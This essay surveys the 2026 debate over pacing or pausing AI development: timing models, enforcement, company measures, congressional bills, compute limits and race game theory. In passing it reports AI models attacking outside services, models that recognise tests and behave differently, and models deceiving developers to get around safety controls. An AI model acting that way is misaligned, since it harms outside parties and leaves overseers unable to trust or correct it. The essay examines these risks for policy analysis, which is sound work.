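Bostrom's timing model is more useful. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, which he sets at 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and declines at a rate *r* as safety research advances. Someone who waits *t* years can expect to live for

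*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

years. The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow. The wait that makes the total largest is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

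or zero if this comes out negative. As in the simpler calculation, waiting is worthwhile until the yearly fall in risk no longer makes up for the people who die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results, among others:

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
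| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only when the risk is high and safety research progresses at a steady, moderate pace. If research makes no progress, people die during the delay without AI becoming any safer. If it progresses very fast, it soon removes most of the risk, so a long wait is unnecessary.

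The best time to launch superintelligence depends on people's preferences as well as on the facts. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. That wait grows to 2.6 years if people value each later year 3 per cent less than the one before. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, they should launch at once. If they also have a typical reluctance to gamble with the years they already have, they should wait a little over a year.

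Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He expects a burst of progress once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it for safety work. In most of his scenarios, the best plan includes a pause of a few months or a few years at that point. Hurrying to reach that point is often worthwhile. In one scenario, with AGI five years away and a 20 per cent risk, the best launch date is 3.7 years earlier than it would be without intervention. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", so he objects mainly to slowing down now.

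He also argues that the case for delay depends on whose interests are counted. People who are young, healthy and well off can wait for better odds. The old, the sick and the very poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should generally favor moving faster. This challenges campaigners for delay, most of whom are neither poor nor dying, but it assumes that the benefits would reach the poor.

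The weakest number in the model is the death rate. Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's figure of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, is much too high, and the actual figure for the world is 0.75 per cent. Bostrom's is higher because he gives everyone the same chance of dying every year, whereas most people die old. With 0.75 per cent in the formula, the eight-month wait becomes about eleven years, and the 9.4-year wait becomes about twenty. The true answers lie somewhere between the original and revised waits, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. So someone who accepted Bostrom's own premises, put the risk at 20 per cent and expected it to fall by a tenth each year could favour a delay of several years.

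Other critics object to the premises. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for rushing abhorrent. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit complained that Bostrom had left out most of what people want, including happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the narrow view all things considered, but that it might be part of a sensible view and was worth working out. He also observed that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. His critics agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

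Medicine might also improve without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would change his answer. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they might sensibly wait fifty years for a safer launch. Barnett doubts that anyone can develop the cures without the dangerous AI. More money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, he says, because the scanners depended on industries that did not yet exist, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects cures for ageing and cancer to depend on similarly broad progress, which would take AI agents able to do almost any kind of work, the same agents that safety researchers fear.

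### Enforcement and the concentration of power

An effective halt needs someone to enforce it. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published by the research and teaching group fast.ai, warned that safety rules could leave the most powerful technology to those rich enough to build the models or unscrupulous enough to steal them, and that such groups might become more powerful than any state. The essay proposed openness instead, including support for models that anyone can download and modify. But nobody can recall a model after releasing it, so openness is a poor safeguard if the model itself is dangerous.

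Carlsmith supports restraint but takes the worry about power seriously. He thinks it is manageable within one country. An AI regulator could approve or refuse new systems without controlling them, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. Companies would submit their safety evidence confidentially and keep competing.

The arrangement is much harder to copy between rival powers, because they have no neutral party that both would trust with their secrets. If the United States showed an international body how its newest model worked, it would have to assume that China would soon know too. Instead, the two countries could share everything, perhaps in a single joint project, or one could become strong enough to impose limits on the other. Either way, a few people might end up controlling the world's only advanced AI. Enforcers would also have to look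 for secret research on algorithms, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance this would require "extremely scary", even with AI tools to protect privacy.

Supporters of restraint can answer that unrestrained AI development already threatens to concentrate power in the company or government that builds advanced AI first. A slower pace would give legislatures and courts more time to prepare. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to work openly, and setting expiry dates on their powers. Even so, one of his central concerns about restraint is that it could concentrate power, especially if one country or alliance enforced it through AI-powered military dominance.

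The dangers of an agreement depend on its terms. MIRI's draft would require very intrusive policing of chips and research, but it would give nobody a superintelligence. A plan that let one authorised project continue might need less policing of ordinary researchers, but it could make the people in charge of that project extraordinarily powerful. Bostrom warns that if a national moratorium exempted military work, AI development would move into the armed forces, where the public could see less of it and a small group might use it to seize power.

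### Whether a temporary halt would end

Nuclear power is the standard example of caution that went on too long. After the late 1970s, American companies started almost no new reactors for about three decades, although no national law forbade them. In the 2023 debate, Barnett cited nuclear power and moratoria on genetic engineering to argue that a pause on AI might last much longer than its supporters intended. If new reactors would have replaced coal plants, the caution also caused deaths from air pollution.

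Bostrom describes how a halt could drag on without anyone deciding to make it permanent. Governments could keep postponing the launch, as a swimmer might keep putting off getting into cold water for another minute. Or the people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, and by then new people with the same preference would have replaced them. He thinks competition would normally prevent this. The danger is greater under a single dominant power or an international body free to choose the date. When a leading company pauses by itself, the pause ends soon after a rival catches up, if not before.

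The comparison with nuclear power is weaker than it looks. High construction costs did much to discourage American utilities from building reactors, existing reactors kept running, and France and China went on building new ones. A permanent halt on superintelligence would require every capable country to keep holding back as the necessary hardware became cheaper. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but doubts humanity could keep to such a decision anyway. Governments change, countries leave agreements, and researchers find methods that need less compute. This should only partly reassure supporters of a halt, because a halt too fragile to become permanent may also end too soon, as Alexander fears.

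Much depends on the conditions for ending a halt. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement requires scientific agreement and public support before its proposed ban is lifted, and determined opponents might be able to withhold either one forever. Carlsmith would prefer a system that judges each new stage of development separately, weighing the benefits of further delay against the harms. Development could then continue, though companies and governments would also have regular opportunities to press for approval.

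### Rules for systems nobody understands

Opponents of regulation also doubt that officials could write good rules for something its own makers do not understand. If nobody can explain why a model acts as it does, it is hard to decide what a safety standard should measure. Bostrom thinks that allowing AGI once it meets certain standards might in theory be better than a ban, but that regulators would struggle to define those standards precisely enough. Bad rules could delay useful products and occupy safety staff with paperwork without reducing the real danger.

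But regulators approve things that nobody fully understands. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without an agreed explanation of how they worked, and drug agencies rely on trial results. Under the safety cases that Carlsmith favours, the developer has to supply the evidence. If it cannot explain why its system is safe, the regulator can refuse permission without understanding the system any better, so their shared ignorance is not a good reason to let the developer go ahead.

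Trials work less well on a capable AI than on an anaesthetic, because the AI might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Even if it doesn't, the tests may be crude. In one version of his model, Bostrom assumes tests that can usually tell a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe from a 20 per cent risk. A regulator could use such tests to block the worst systems, but not to find out whether another year's delay had lowered the risk by three-quarters of a percentage point.

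## The case for a managed slowdown by companies and governments

Many policies lie between a halt and full speed, and by late 2026 most people who favoured one called it "pacing". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as setting the speed of AI development according to how well institutions can cope with it. He thinks a pause would be a blunder, since development would resume later from a worse position. But he also complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. This lets opponents attack proposals that nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that no actual rule would bring.

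*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing by its results, as influencing when developers in a country or the world pass a given level of capability. This is a useful test because several measures that companies and legislators proposed in 2026 would make AI development safer or more open without slowing it.

### Having the option to stop

Carlsmith argues for preparing early to slow AI development. This preparation matters most when a warning arrives. Suppose a company's tests show that its next model will probably be dangerous, and nobody yet knows how to fix it. If stopping would mean losing its investors or its market, the company may well go ahead despite the warning.

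Someone who puts the risk from the next generation of models at 2 per cent might oppose any slowdown this year but still want inspectors, audited records of how companies use their chips, and a legal power to stop a training run, in case that estimate rises to 20 per cent. These measures would take time to set up. Leicht adds a political reason for starting early. He expects governments to try to pace AI at some point, perhaps after more accidents, and thinks they will use a flawed method if nobody has prepared a better one.

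Mechanisms for slowing AI development have drawbacks even when nobody uses them. Audits take staff time, and an official who can stop a dangerous training run can also stop a political enemy's harmless one. Amodei wants the government to have this power, but only under a well-defined procedure that leaves little room for secret or arbitrary decisions.

### Why Amodei thinks the time has come

In September 2026 Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The second was that OpenAI models had attacked outside services in July. He wrote that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that such agents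 might be only six to twelve months away.

Amodei thinks the 2023 letter came too early because the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or do much deception or hacking. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. The models of 2026 can do all these things, so researchers can observe how bad behaviour arises and test ways to prevent it. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it for alignment. Bostrom's timing model supports a similar conclusion, since its most valuable pauses usually come late, when there is a real system to study.

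This is a good argument that a delay is worth more now than in 2023, but a weaker one that the earlier delay would have been worthless. Amodei also wants more time for the public to debate how society should use AI, which people could have done in 2023. Governments could also have started developing the auditing methods they still lacked three years later.

His September plan has three steps that need not happen in order. AI companies would admit outside evaluators permanently. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

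### Evaluators inside the companies

The evaluators would come from organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and would have roughly the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. If a model has learned to recognise tests and behave well in them, someone who watched its training is more likely to find out.

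Amodei values admitting evaluators because it would let outsiders verify later promises, though it doesn't slow development by itself. If several companies agree to hold back, each will want to know that the others are doing so. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei reported in November that evaluators had begun work there.

He cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. David Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have influence only because the government can impose serious penalties on banks. He is right about the voluntary version of the idea, because evaluators whom a company has invited can embarrass it but can't fine it, and the company could later ask them to leave. Amodei's November essay partly answers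 the objection. In it he asks for a law that would require every frontier company to admit evaluators and would let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, even if the company meant to use it only internally.

### A waiting period for new models

Amodei also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but that term is hard to define. AI companies have used AI for years to write code that filters training data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient, and nobody thinks this is dangerous. At the other extreme, a model might build its own successor with no human involvement or understanding, and the successor might do the same. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to allow that. But a ban on only the extreme case might take effect too late, and a ban on all use of AI in AI research would cover much ordinary programming.

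He proposes a waiting period as a solution. After training a frontier model significantly more capable than its predecessors, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. He says the company could use the new model for safety research in the meantime, and evaluators would have time to look for faults before the model helped design its successor.

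Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps a chain reaction from running away. Each new model speeds up work on the next one, and the rule would add a pause to each round. During the pause, the company could continue its research with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. For this reason, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, expect the rule to delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by months rather than years.

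Anyone enforcing the rule would also need to know how a company was using its chips. A company could say it was waiting while running the new model in an unmonitored data centre. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even rules that don't mention compute depend on audited accounts of how companies use it. Embedded evaluators might be able to provide part of that account if they could see all of the company's computing, not only the projects it chose to show them.

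### What Anthropic has done by itself

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The largest of its other measures is a delay in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. The company postponed it by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" for an industry whose leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no security or safety incident had prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he was willing to extend it.

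Anthropic also says it has moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work and paused the general release of new frontier models.

Some of these measures slow AI development much more directly than others. Pausing releases keeps a model away from people who might misuse it, but Anthropic can still use the model in its own research. Delaying pretraining postpones one large model while other research continues, and Lifland reports that, in modelling, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The waiting period and the transfer of staff affect the research itself. Lifland would prefer a much longer wait than 14 days, but he welcomes the experiment, partly because it lets a company practise the technique before anyone has to rely on it.

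Amodei hopes that other companies will copy such measures, in what he calls a "race to the top". He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which usually makes those companies much more interested in the practice. He admits that a leading company has more of this influence, and that by staying in the lead it also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, calls this a bad trade-off. He thinks Anthropic's own safety standards are still badly inadequate, so rivals who matched them would not be safe either.

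### What other companies have agreed to

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, reacted favourably to the September essay (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). About two weeks after it appeared, their companies joined Google, Meta, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amodei says the accord also encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators.

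A company could keep all those promises and still develop its models as fast as it liked. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Under the accord, OpenAI, Google (which owns Google DeepMind) and the others agreed to have their work checked, but they did not adopt Anthropic's waiting period or its delay in training. The employees' letter on pacing does not bind their employers either.

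The accord may not stay voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by December a White House body called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. In the same week, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for standards to keep people in control of the future as superintelligence approaches, which is much vaguer than a promise to wait 60 days.

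### Competition law

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to its rivals, so AI companies might all prefer to slow down together. An agreement to do so could be illegal in the United States, where antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A pact among the largest AI companies to hold back better models would look much like a cartel. Amodei says that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need the government's support.

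A bill in Congress would make a managed slowdown slightly easier. Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) describes the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, introduced in July. The bill would let companies share information about AI security risks and, after giving written notice, coordinate to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models. The Attorney General could sue to stop anyone who abused the exemption. Google and the Future of Life Institute endorsed the bill, though its sponsors presented it chiefly as a defence against foreign companies that copy American models by training on their answers.

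The exemption is too narrow for pacing, because it covers only agreements about *deployment*. If the companies jointly promised to train new models more slowly, or to spend less on capabilities research, they might still be breaking the law.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable even if the companies are sincere about safety. Companies that agreed to do less research would save a lot of money, and customers might wait longer and pay more for better models. If the leaders also persuaded smaller firms to accept the same limits, those firms might never catch up. The government can avoid much of this problem by setting the limits itself, since the companies then don't need to make a deal with one another.

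American rules would not bind Chinese companies, so Amodei's plan includes global coordination. He wants the United States to seek agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. He also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline does not limit how fast either country develops AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones to some extent even without an agreement, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable research to steal.

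### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. This comparison draws on Hashim and colleagues:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
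|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models | Government approval for each advanced model | Federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |
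| Limits on the pace of research | None | None | The regulator can impose them |

The FRONTIER Act would slow a company mainly when the government judged one of its models dangerous enough to block. Under the original version, which Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, a new under secretary of commerce would license independent verifiers, receive reports of serious incidents, and have 180 days to write the main rules. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Obernolte's office also promised a single national standard in place of a patchwork of state laws. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally backed it.

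The MONITOR Act would require every advanced model to get approval before its release. This would be less of a change than it sounds. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the Trump administration's reviews of new models already amount to a licensing system, although the president's executive order of 2 June said that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect put the administration's practice into law.

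But a company could keep its best model in-house, use it to develop the next one, and never apply for approval to release it. If AI is now speeding up AI research as much as Amodei thinks, a rule about releases can delay what customers get while doing very little about that speedup, which worries him most.

The SAFE AI Act comes closer to dealing with that process. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release. The regulator, CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), could limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities or the resources used to develop them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI could presumably use these powers to impose a waiting period like Amodei's. Developers would also be liable for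 unintended actions their models took against other people. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties, which would address Karpf's complaint about evaluators with no enforcement power.

Most of the act would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the main rules would start in July 2028, but Amodei warned in September about agents that might exist by some time in 2027. He had complained about this sort of mismatch in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The Commerce Secretary could, however, issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost as soon as the act passed.

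Amodei's requests to Congress fall somewhere between these bills. He wants companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and he wants government agencies or licensed outsiders to test the models. He also wants the embedded evaluators, the waiting period and the power to block models. He says states should be free to go further in most areas, and a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. These requests are much tougher than a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged that draft considerably weaker than the original FRONTIER Act.

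### Limiting research compute or assessing safety

Amodei would let the government block models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. The AI Futures Project thinks this is the wrong way to slow development right now. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover 2026) sets out the project's objections to a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it cannot.

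One objection is about timing. Westover compares the system to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. This would be unwise even for a driver who knows exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may work less well than expected. A company can also create danger without deploying anything. For example, if its security is poor, someone could steal its research and use it to build a harmful model.

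The other main objection is that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, the cases would be complicated and disputed, and there would be great pressure to let development continue. Westover expects companies would carry on much as before, but with formal approval.

Carlsmith answered a similar worry by saying that a regulator can refuse permission when the developer has no good evidence. If auditors did that, and Westover is right that no good evidence exists, the system would stop dangerous models altogether, which is stricter than most supporters of pacing want. Westover doubts that auditors would resist so much money and political pressure, and this seems a fair worry about any body that must repeatedly refuse the same few companies. But the AI Futures Project does not reject safety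 assessments entirely. Lifland wants the government to be able to block models, even though its decisions will be contestable, because he trusts the companies' own judgement even less.

The project would rather limit the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. Companies would then move compute out of capabilities research. In one example, a company cuts the share of its compute spent on capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent. The share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, and the share for other research, such as safety, rises from 4 to 11 per cent. The company could then sell much more computing power to customers, which should make the slowdown less painful.

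A limit on capabilities research has a practical advantage, because auditors would not have to decide whether a model was safe. They would still have to decide what counts as capabilities research, and companies would have reason to argue about it. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and a company short of research compute would want to call it safety work.

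A limit set as a percentage also loosens in absolute terms as a company buys more chips. In Larsen and Dean's example, once the company's total compute had grown about 3.4 times, it would be doing as much capabilities research as before the limit, though still far less than it could have done without one. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would gain about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable.

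*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) is a partial reply to the case for cutting capabilities research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, and asks where extra compute for safety should come from. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but also delays the better services that customers would eventually get. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive.

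In Gan's main scenario, the company takes the compute from customers and spends most of it early. This lowers an assumed 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51 per cent, and an assumed 25 per cent chance to 14 per cent. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. This is awkward for Larsen and Dean, whose example gives customers more compute and relies on slower research to reduce the danger.

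But Gan's regulator can let customers lose only a certain amount of service, and must let each new capability arrive by a deadline. Someone who believed the risk was 75 per cent would hardly be satisfied with 51, and would probably want to drop the deadlines. Gan's result therefore applies to a slowdown that is short by design, and doesn't show whether a much longer one would be worth the lost service.

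## Whether AI developers are locked in a race

A common objection to slowing down, whether by one company for six weeks or one country for several years, is that a less careful rival will take the lead. People who raise it often assume that each side does better by going faster, whatever the other side does. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can show when this is true.

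### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Grace begins with an ordinary arms race between two players. Building weapons costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10 units. If both build or neither does, nobody takes anything. The first number in each cell is Player 1's gain or loss, and the second is Player 2's.

| | Player 2 builds | Player 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
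| **Player 1 builds** | −1, −1 | 9, −10 |
| **Player 1 holds back** | −10, 9 | 0, 0 |

If Player 2 builds, Player 1 loses 1 by building too and 10 by holding back. If Player 2 holds back, Player 1 gains 9 by building and nothing by holding back. Player 1 should therefore build either way. The same is true for Player 2, so both build and lose 1, when they would have lost nothing if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back doesn't solve it, because each player does better by breaking the promise even if the other is certain to keep it. The players need something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for building.

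In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases hares goes home with nothing. Each therefore prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and hares otherwise. Both arrangements are stable because neither hunter gains by being the only one to switch. Neither has a reason to break an agreement to hunt the stag, but each has to trust that the other will keep it.

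### A race that might destroy everything

Grace then adds the danger that makes people want to slow AI down. Building still costs 1, and a lone builder still takes 10 from the other player if the world survives. But if anyone builds, there is a probability *p* that AI destroys everything, in which case both players lose 10. On average, a player can expect:

- −1 − 10*p* if both build
- −1 − 10*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 9 − 20*p*, if only this player builds
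- −10 if only the other player builds, because either the AI or the rival takes everything
- 0 if neither builds

If the other player holds back, building is the better choice only when 9 − 20*p* is greater than 0, which means *p* is below 0.45. If the other player builds, building is the better choice when −1 − 10*p* is greater than −10, which means *p* is below 0.9.

| Chance that building destroys everything | Best choice | Kind of game |
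|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | Build, whatever the other does | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Between 0.45 and 0.9 | Do the same as the other | Stag hunt |
| Above 0.9 | Hold back, whatever the other does | No dilemma |

Above 0.9, the players don't need a treaty. Grace compares this situation to the worldwide habit of not eating sand, which people keep up without any agreement because hardly anyone would gain by breaking it. They only have to know what sand is like. Her main example is in the middle range, with *p* at 0.5:

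| | Player 2 builds | Player 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 builds** | −6, −6 | −1, −10 |
| **Player 1 holds back** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player who expects the other to hold back should now do the same, since building alone would lose 1. But holding back is the better bet only if the player is more than 80 per cent sure that the other will hold back too.

Grace invented these payoffs, and points out that human extinction is not really ten times as bad as the cost of building powerful AI. Suppose each player loses 100 units from extinction instead of 10, with everything else unchanged. Building alone is then worthwhile only if *p* is below about 8 per cent, and at *p* = 0.5 a player needs to be only 8 per cent sure that the other will hold back for holding back to be the better choice. So two governments could be in a stag hunt even if they both think the chance of disaster is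 far below 50 per cent.

The upper threshold stays at 0.9 however bad extinction is, because in this game the first player to build exposes the world to the full risk and a second builder adds nothing to it. So the badness of extinction gives players no reason to stay out of a race that has already started, though it is a strong reason not to start one. In reality, a second project probably would add some risk, because it could fail in its own way. Carlsmith notes that if the added risk were large enough, going slowly could be the best choice even against a rushing rival.

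### How good the shared outcome has to be

Carlsmith gives an example in which two countries could build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds it first and 60 per cent if the rival does. If humanity survives, the country that built it first leads the new global order. If neither country rushes, the eventual risk of extinction falls to 10 per cent, and the resulting order is somewhere between one led by your country and one led by the rival.

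If the rival rushes, you have a strong reason to rush as well, since your winning would be both safer and better for you. If the rival holds back, the better choice depends on how much you value the shared outcome. If extinction counts as 0 and an order led by your own country counts as 1, rushing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of the shared outcome. Holding back is therefore better if the shared outcome is worth more than 5/9, or about 0.56.

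That condition is not demanding. If the shared outcome is worth halfway between a world led by you and a world led by your rival, it is good enough as long as the rival's world is worth more than a ninth of yours. A government would prefer to rush only if it saw its rival's victory as almost as bad as extinction, or worse. Some people do see it that way. Grace reports that friends of hers argued that a rival might make some foolish version of its values permanent. But she suspects that most humans with access to vast intelligence could create a similarly good future.

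Confidence in one's own safety work can also keep a race going. If your country thought its own rush carried a 20 per cent risk instead of 50, holding back would be the better choice only if the shared outcome were worth at least 8/9. An overconfident government might therefore race even if it had little against its rival.

Grace also built a model in which racing can be a mistake even when the other side is already racing. Each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and each benefits from some of the other's safety research. In one example, unaligned AGI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of making a mediocre future permanent. The rival puts no effort into safety and is slightly more likely than the player to use victory badly. If the player also ignored safety, it would have a 50 per cent chance of winning. Putting all its effort into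 safety reduces that chance to zero but is still the better choice, because its safety work is half as useful to the rival as to itself, which makes the rival, the probable winner, much less dangerous.

That result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace warns that her models are flawed in many ways. But restraint can still be the better choice even if it gives someone else the lead.

### When a halt serves a country's own interests

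Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tried to calculate when a moratorium on superintelligence would suit a purely self-interested state. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI and ruining both countries. A pausing state is less likely to win, but its AI is safe if it does.

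The choice depends on four quantities. The first is the gap in ability between the two states, Δ. The second is the winner's advantage, *W*, which is 1 if the winner takes everything and 0 if losing is just as good as winning. The third is uncertainty about the technology, σ, which makes the stronger state less sure of winning. The fourth is the harm from losing control, *C*, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

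Let *s* be the chance that a racing winner stays in control, here 0.85, and let *P* be a state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. For the stronger state, *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival who pauses improves a state's odds by a factor of e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. A state should pause if its rival also pauses when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1

and should pause even if its rival races when

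*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Conditions | Cost at which to pause if the rival pauses | Cost at which to pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Safe loser keeps 30% of the prize (σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

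In the first row, a safe defeat is worth 0, so a cost of 1.6 means that catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. Below 1.6, both states race; between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt; and above 8.9, each should pause even if the other races. Anyone who thinks human extinction is much worse than living under a rival's dominance could easily put the cost above 1.6, but putting it above 8.9 is a much stronger judgement.

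A large lead makes it easier for the leader to pause, but not for the state behind it. Suppose that, under the conditions in the first row, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states race or both pause. It should pause if the cost is above about 1.4, even if its rival races, because it would still have a 62 per cent chance of winning. The rival would keep racing until the cost reached about 3.6. Between those figures, the leader does best by pausing and the rival by racing, so the rival's racing would not show that the leader was wrong to pause.

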